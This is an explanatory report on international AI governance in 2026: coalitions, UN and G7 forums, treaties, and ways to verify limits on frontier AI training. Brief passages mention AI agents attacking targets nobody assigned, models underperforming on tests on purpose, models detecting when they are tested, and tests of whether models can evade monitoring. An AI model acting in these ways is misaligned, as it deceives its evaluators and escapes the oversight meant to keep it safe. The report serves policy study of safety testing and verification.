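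New sources of leverage take time to create. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge gives the example of Vietnam, which hopes to raise its share of global chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent over ten years. Frontier developers may have released dozens of new models by then.

Markets and testing are less dramatic but easier to use, because a government can apply them in small steps and keep doing so. If all twenty countries that signed the Call for Control agreed to accept the same independent test, a developer that passed it once could sell in all of them, rather than face what might be twenty sets of requirements. That would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, even if their home governments didn't care. There is some demand for testing expertise. After Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary,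 said many countries wanted to learn from its work, Reuters reported.

### Proposals to restrain the leaders

Some researchers think middle powers should go much further. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement whose members would together deter anyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China. A middle power that allies itself with the winner of the race has little control over whether the winner will respect its sovereignty, or whether the winner's AI will kill everyone first. On this reasoning, stopping the race is worth a large sacrifice.

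The conclusion follows if governments believe that superintelligence is close and probably disastrous, but most have not said so. Members would also have to stay united while Washington or Beijing offered each a separate deal. Twenty countries acting together might withstand a threat of tariffs, but one whose exports go mostly to the United States could give in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, but it therefore needs their consent, which the middle-power plan tries to do without.

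Other proposals aim for bargaining power. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that middle powers pool the cost of developing advanced AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. He thinks such a project probably won't happen, because governments would have to borrow for a speculative venture exposed to American pressure. It would also add another developer to the race, which raises the risk of disaster in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

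Forethought, a research group, considers a trade in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. The middle powers might fear that Washington would break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Forethought suggests that, at a much later stage, allies could demand "kill switches" on American data centres. No American government is likely to accept that now, but the suggestion addresses a real weakness in chip leverage, which lasts only as long as the stronger side needs the chips.

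### Three weapons treaties that smaller states started

Smaller states have led on dangerous technology before, with very different results.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed measures against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. Ireland had put the idea on the agenda and kept it there, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text. They submitted identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Both powers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own.

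In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, without the participation of the United States, Russia or China. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty. They negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament forums, where a few states could have blocked a ban. The treaty still achieved a great deal without the great powers because its members had mines of their own to give up. They destroyed tens of millions, and the legal trade in mines almost ended.

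The nuclear weapons ban of 2017 had similar support at the start, with 122 states voting to adopt it. The Netherlands, a NATO member, cast the only vote against. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up a weapon because of it. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as the landmine ban did for mines, although the treaty's members had no nuclear weapons to destroy.

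Smaller states can therefore achieve something without the great powers when they control enough of the activity. They control enough of the use of frontier AI, but not enough of its development. The twenty signatories of the Call for Control could stop their hospitals and ministries from using untested agents, require companies that sell to them to report breaches, and share those reports. If countries that train no dangerous models banned training them, the ban would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban. To limit training, they would need to follow Ireland's example and find a rule that both leading powers want. The best candidate may be a rule to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals, which Washington and Beijing have already discussed. But Ireland's proposal took ten years to become a treaty, and AI will probably change far more in that time than nuclear weapons did.

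### Do these coalitions weaken the UN?

Carney describes his foreign policy as "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries work on different problems. Michael Manulak of Carleton University objects that such coalitions displace UN bodies and depend on the people now in office. CityNews' *Critics warn UN is being sidelined as Carney pushes for ‘flexible’ coalitions* (2026) reports his view that they can move fast in a crisis but lack the institutional roots to stay effective. Adam Chapnick of Canada's Royal Military College told a parliamentary committee that when Ottawa pays less attention to the UN, Beijing finds it easier to gain influence there.

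David Angell, a senior official at Canada's foreign ministry, replied that the shift was temporary and described the coalitions as a rapid response to a serious situation. "We don't have time", he said, summarising Carney's view. Finland's ambassador to Canada, Hanna-Leena Korteniemi, added that small coalitions can create momentum that strengthens the wider system.

The charge that AI coalitions bypass the UN is only partly fair. The Call for Control asks UN members to consider a new institution, and the landmine ban shows that a treaty negotiated outside the usual forums can later win members from every region. Waiting for the whole UN also seems unlikely to produce stricter rules while the United States opposes them. But the coalitions have a representation problem. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, but no African government signed the Paris call, whose members plan to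 write the common framework for testing.

Manulak's point about dependence on particular leaders is stronger. Britain's G20 programme switched from growth to AI within a year, after a change of prime minister, and another prime minister could switch it back. Even a treaty does not remove this risk entirely. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which signed the Call for Control, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. But the ban outlasted Axworthy, who left office in 2000, because its members had ratified it, met regularly and paid for a small permanent staff. None of the four initiatives of autumn 2026 has its own staff or budget yet.

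## What can the United Nations, treaties and the G7 do?

The coalitions of autumn 2026 could save time by working through organisations that already have members, staff and rules, but each of the main candidates lacks something that AI safety needs.

| Forum | Force of its decisions | Main gain for AI safety | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, 193 states | Recommendations, though it can set up and fund UN bodies | Every state has a vote and none has a veto | It can't oblige any state to regulate a developer |
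| UN Security Council, 15 states | Can bind every UN member | One vote could create a worldwide duty | Any of five permanent members can block it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binds the states that ratify it | Legal duties, with regular reports on how states meet them | China is outside, and so is defence |
| G7, seven rich democracies and the EU | Voluntary | Detailed texts within months | China and all developing countries are outside |

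### The General Assembly and its dialogue

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution that encouraged safeguards for AI and wider access to it. In July it adopted a China-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and each power supported the other's text. Agreement was easy partly because neither resolution was binding. China has since pursued the subject through a "Group of Friends", an informal group of UN members, which its ambassador addressed in May 2026 (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

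The Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a broader UN agreement on digital technology, had more practical effect because it led to two new bodies, the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Russia tried to add a clause to the agreement package that would have limited the UN's role in domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. A great power that loses a vote in the Assembly, as the United States did over the panel's members, can still ignore the result.

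The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, 22 months after the Compact. It produced a summary by its two chairs, published in September, but no text negotiated by governments. The chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

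Governments also disagree about who should take part. At the Dialogue, Swiss minister Albert Rösti wanted a process that gave companies, scientists and civil society a real role, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Russia has since told the Security Council that such talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Only governments can make law, but if they met alone, most of them would be discussing systems that only the companies have examined.

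The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance before a review of the Compact in September 2027. These would not be binding either. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would suit this format, since it would require little of governments and other forums could use it.

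### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

As chair of the Security Council in September 2026, France called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. Britain had called a formal Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and the Council discussed AI again in September 2025, when South Korea was chair. The 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists the questions for members, including how diplomacy could contain the risks and how testing could keep up with the technology.

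Four guests spoke first: Yoshua Bengio of the UN panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The table lists what the first three proposed, based mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Subject | Bengio | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts | Notice of incidents that matter for global security |
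| Testing and standards | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify that states keep their commitments |
| Limits | Licences for frontier AI | Companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can control it | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

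All three wanted incident reporting, which needs no global regulator. Bengio's licensing proposal would go furthest, because developers would need official permission to proceed. Only national governments have the authority to issue licences, so the United States and China could introduce licensing without the UN.

Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can", he said, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The companies' own speeches give this some support. Altman told the meeting that OpenAI had once slowed development on its own over safety concerns, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each release safe. The companies still have a partial defence,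 because a company that slows down alone can end up like the careful state in the prisoner's dilemma.

Delangue's main proposal, the most specific of the day, was to make companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Such records would have helped Hugging Face work out who had broken into its servers. Attackers could also learn from them, which is one reason Altman is interested in secure channels. Delangue also argued for more open-source AI, so that powerful tools do not stay with a few companies and countries. His company's business depends on open models, but his experience of the July attack supports the point about defenders.

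### How the members answered

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France also had to show that AI belonged in the Security Council, which deals with international peace and security. It argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which people can use for peaceful or harmful ends.

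Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He asked for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and stronger defences. He proposed no action for the Council and pointed instead to Britain's plans for the G20.

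Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told other governments to regulate for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. Russia's representative similarly said that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI.

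China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His position sounds closer to France's than to America's, but he did not offer to put Chinese developers under any international check.

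Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, raised a different objection, that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had too little part in shaping, according to the Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Her objection applies to the Council as much as to the G7, since 178 UN members have no seat on the Council.

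No binding decision followed, and none was likely. France had called a briefing, where members make speeches, so there was no draft resolution to vote on. A binding resolution would have needed nine votes and no veto, and two permanent members had just said that control should stay with national governments. Even a non-binding Council statement needs every member's consent. Earlier that month, members had held tense talks over a statement on terrorism, partly because of its wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

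### What a binding resolution could do

The Stimson Center observes that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. That fairly describes the Dialogue, but the Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members want the same thing. It adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 11 September attacks. The resolution required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and no treaty could have bound so many countries in that time.

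Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is a closer model for AI. It requires every state to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, but lets each country write its own law. A similar resolution on AI could require states to make developers test whether a model would help a novice produce a pathogen, and to keep dangerous versions from the public.

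A duty on states to control AI models would give Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons some practical effect. The ban alone would add little, because states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 have already promised not to make such weapons by any method, and Security Council Resolution 1540 already covers terrorists who try. The duty to control models would be new, and it would leave legislation to national parliaments, as Kratsios wants.

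Washington and Beijing have already discussed keeping such models from criminals, so a resolution like this is less far-fetched than a global regulator, though both would have to accept a new international duty on their companies. Many states took years to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 required, and the committee that tracks their progress has little power to speed them up. Such delays matter less for frontier AI than they did for weapons materials, because two countries' laws would cover most of the developers.

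### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. A committee began preparatory work in 2019, and the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the first ten signatories. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

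The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

The Council of Europe's AI convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Parties must assess and reduce risks to these, make sure people can find out when AI has affected their rights, and provide remedies. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same duties or address the risks in another way. Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic do falls into this second category, so the treaty's effect on frontier developers would depend mostly on national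 law.

Three exclusions narrow it further:

- a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law
- national defence is outside the convention altogether
- research on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

States would probably not have agreed to a treaty that covered their armies and intelligence services. But the first two exclusions leave out AI in military command, and a government could cite national security to exempt an order like the American suspension of Fable 5. The third is better suited to the events of 2026. It would exempt a hacking test confined to a laboratory, but probably not one in which agents can reach other people's data.

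The convention also contains the beginnings of a duty to warn. Parties are to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. Australia, which helped negotiate the text, could have cited this clause in the Medicare case if the convention had bound both Australia and the United States. However, the clause sets no deadline and names no office.

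### The G7's code and its questionnaire

The G7 works much faster. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI by 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code is voluntary, has eleven points and sets no thresholds. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, protect them from theft, help people identify AI-made content, and work towards sharing information about incidents with governments and each other.

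The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started a reporting framework in February 2025 so that companies could show they were following the code. A company answers a standard set of questions about how it finds and manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, none of them Chinese, had reported by the OECD's first review in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

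Companies that fill in the OECD's questionnaire all answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare them more easily than by reading their safety frameworks, which are each organized differently. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and a company that doesn't take part loses only reputation. The questionnaire is most useful as a form that a regulator could later make compulsory.

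The G7's 2026 summit, at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, took place during the suspension of Fable 5. Small groups are supposed to benefit from trust between their members, but G7 membership had not given America's six partners any right to advance warning or to see the evidence.

### Many members or strict rules?

Agreements that need everyone's consent tend to settle at what the least willing member will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. A small group can leave out reluctant countries and agree to go further, but its rules then don't cover the countries it left out.

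The invented example about smaller states, in which American developers create 6 percentage points of yearly risk and Chinese developers create 4, helps compare a weak agreement among all states with strict G7 rules. If every state signs a weak text that reduces the risk by a tenth, the yearly risk to each state falls by 1 point. If the G7 adopts strict rules that halve the risk from American developers, the risk falls by 3 points for every country, including those outside the G7. If the United States and China both adopted the same rules, it would fall by 5 points. If only the other 191 UN members adopted them, the risk would not fall.

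On these numbers, an agreement's effect depends more on how strict its rules are and whether they reach the developers than on how many members it has. That favours starting with a small group, provided it includes at least one of the two leading AI countries. The G7 includes the United States, but the US currently opposes strict rules.

Wide membership becomes more important later. If only a few countries have rules, a developer can move its work to one that doesn't, and anyone can run an open-weight model almost anywhere. An agreement that treats all countries alike is also harder for a government to dismiss as protection for rich countries' companies. But states asked to join late will find the main terms already settled, which is what Wagner complained about. A small group could reduce the problem by inviting a few developing countries to help draft the rules.

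### Choosing a forum

States can also choose the forum where they expect to do best, which scholars call forum shopping. China prefers the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and the United States prefers groups whose members it can choose. France wants the UN to adopt rules while France holds the chair there, and Britain wants the G20 to adopt principles while Britain holds the chair there.

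Having several forums makes evasion easier, because a government can avoid the one where others might hold it to a commitment while attending all the rest. It also burdens small foreign ministries, which in 2027 will have the Global Dialogue in May, the Geneva summit in June, the review of the Digital Compact in September and the G20 in November. If each forum defines an incident differently, a company may have to report the same breach in several ways, or may find a definition under which it doesn't have to report at all.

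The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of institutions can adapt better than a single institution, because a deadlock in one does not stop the others. They were writing about climate change, and a later agreement supports their argument. Hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments made slow progress on limiting them in the UN climate talks, so in 2016 they agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty meant to protect the ozone layer.

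Something similar happened with AI in one week of September 2026. On Wednesday, the United States rejected global governance in the Security Council. By the end of the week, it had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a small version of what Bengio, Altman and Amodei had asked the Council for. If the UN had been the only forum, there would probably have been no agreement.

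But that channel covers only two countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol covered every important producer of the gases and the countries that used them. Having several forums protects against deadlock only if a deal made in one can spread to the others. Washington and Beijing could publish their definition of an incident, and the chairs of the second Dialogue could then offer it to everyone else in May.

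## Could a limit on frontier AI be checked?

The United States and China could share a definition of an AI incident without looking inside each other's laboratories. A joint slowdown would be harder to arrange, because a state that kept its word while its rival secretly carried on would fall behind. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, which raised the question of how to verify that a rival had slowed down.

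### What the companies proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face breach had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take long enough over each one to make it safe, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

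- each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

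Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei would first seek agreement with China on banning AI help with biological weapons and on testing before release. A "speed limit" on AI self-improvement might follow. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, but he did not name a limit. Neither did Elon Musk of xAI, who wrote only "Dario is right", as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports.

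The proposals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) set out principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

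Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The commentator still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has this kind of legal leverage over the other country's AI companies.

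*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that checks between states should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, even if a state spends billions of dollars on evading the rules. A 100-day run would then take more than 27 years.

### Six ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Ready now? |
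|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating AI chips | More computing power than a state has declared | Smuggled or secretly made chips; what any chip is doing | The size and location of data centres | Partly; nobody has a full register of chips already sold |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres and their electricity use | Small or disguised sites; the purpose of the computing | Little that a rival cannot already see | Yes |
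| Site inspections | Undeclared chips and altered equipment | Sites that inspectors do not know about | Security arrangements, hardware and perhaps model designs | Technically yes, but the two leaders have not agreed to them |
| Checking training records | Runs that differ from what the developer declared | Runs that the developer left out | Training data and methods | Only in research |
| Chips that report their own use | A chip's location and how much it has computed | Older chips and chips that someone has tampered with | Patterns of use | Location checks exist; reports that a rival could trust do not |
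| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and forged records | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but nobody can rely on one coming forward |

Chips are a natural place to start because they are physical objects and very few factories make the most advanced ones. But a register of chips has to be extremely accurate. If a country owns two million advanced chips and the register misses 2 per cent, 40,000 are unaccounted for, which is enough to train a frontier model.

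Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, so their power use can swing in a recognisable way. But an operator can hide the swings with batteries or dummy calculations.

A developer would make its training records checkable by saving copies of a model at regular points and logging the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some of these segments at random, run them again and check whether each produced the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, re-running 30 of them would expose the fraud about 96 per cent of the time. The results would not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The method would not detect a run the developer never recorded, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared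 work with what all the chips on the site could have done.

Timing a chip's reply to a coded message shows roughly where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Reporting what the chip has computed is harder, and the buyer must also trust that the reporting device does nothing else. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its chips, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking.

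*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. One layer can catch what another misses. For example, a device might not detect a forged log, but an engineer who helped forge it could report it. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical access can often replace missing technology, so what can be verified depends partly on how many inspectors a state will admit.

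Anthropic's experience suggests that developers will not easily admit inspectors. The company let METR study its internal data and interview its staff, and METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company "redacted a lot" of the published report, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. That is a good safety reason for secrecy, and it would apply even more to inspectors from a rival state. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the evaluators now working inside the laboratories also get less than the full access the companies promised.

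The evaluators' independence is also a difficulty. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators.

### How long would a compute limit last?

Many proposals would limit training compute, because it leaves physical traces and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

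The next table applies that rate to a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 does in training, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| When | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
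| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1 megawatt |

A 40-megawatt site is easy to find, but a one-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary office building. Its 800 chips are close to the 750 at which the new American rule on remote access applies. Even the hundredfold obstacle described above would be temporary, because a cheat with a hundredth of the permitted computing power could match today's result after about two and a half years.

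This is already a problem for government thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Most of those models therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, though the law covers Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model.

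In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. Both can be right, since a limit of 10²⁶ might still have caught the very largest models but would have missed others that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

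Governments could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to watch universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres. A fixed limit could still gain time, especially if researchers need large experiments to find more efficient methods. In that case the limit would also slow efficiency gains, though nobody knows by how much.

### Could tests of ability replace it?

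In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead basing the limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss means better prediction, so each laboratory would promise not to go below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers now greatly improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks and does not change the pretraining loss. IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index of general ability that Anthropic uses.

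| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to game the figure. He prefers to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside audits.

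Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly than compute does, and they do not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But testers need the model, which a rival state may not hand over, and they can start only after the developer has built it. A developer can also train a model to underperform on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Even honest testers can get different results, as the safety institutes found.

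Compute thresholds therefore work best for deciding which models to test. Anthropic proposed something like this in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. Officials would review the criteria every year and eventually move to capability thresholds. A large budget is a sensible second criterion because it doesn't shrink when algorithms improve, but a secret state project would not publish its accounts.

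### Uranium, germs and missiles

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for checking a limit on AI. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The system failed badly at least once, before the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

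The agency also has a stable threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the amount of computing needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which Western governments properly understood only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The same objections apply to AI because the chips that serve customers can also train a dangerous model, much as the fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons.

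For now, frontier training resembles the nuclear case because it needs large, scarce equipment, and the biological case because it is ambiguous. If training keeps getting more efficient, the nuclear comparison will become less useful.

Governments have also chosen rules they had the means to check. According to The New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where outsiders could not reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those capped missiles, which satellites could count. Outsiders cannot yet measure how fast AI is improving itself.

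### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further than Amodei's plan. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Developers would have to report smaller runs of 10²² operations or more before starting them. People could keep using today's AI, but companies could no longer train new models at anything near the present scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably trained with about twenty times the proposed maximum.

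To enforce the limit, members would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor its use. Members would also monitor chip factories, allow inspections of suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. As a last resort, they could disable a dangerous project themselves.

The limit of 16 chips looks less extreme when gains in training efficiency are taken into account. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training became six times more efficient each year, they could get the same result in about ten months after one year of gains, and in about 50 days after two. This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction is the hardest part to check, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm with very little equipment.

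Aaron Scher argued in a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that its measures have some precedent and that any such treaty must let states verify what others are doing. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist and that new methods of building AI could make its limits less effective.

### Would partial checks be enough?

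Sceptics expect states to cheat on a limit, or to refuse one for fear that others will cheat. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also says in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that "we do not have the verification technology" to be confident that China had stopped. If a single hidden project could give its owner a decisive lead, even a small chance of missing it might be unacceptable.

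A rule needs less checking when states gain less by breaking it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1 would deter cheating only if inspectors caught at least half of all cheats. With the same penalty, catching one in twenty would be enough for a rule that a state would gain only 0.05 by breaking.

Governments could check some modest rules without entering a laboratory. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree that companies must not release models that help people make biological weapons. American testers could then download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and see how much it helped, while Chinese testers could buy access to an American model. Neither side could test an unreleased model this way, so the rule would do much more against misuse than against a loss of control during development.

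The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit the electrical capacity of new data centres. Satellites and power records could already reveal large violations. Developers could still train anything on existing chips, and better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit, but it would slow the growth in computing power that developers hope to use for recursive self-improvement.

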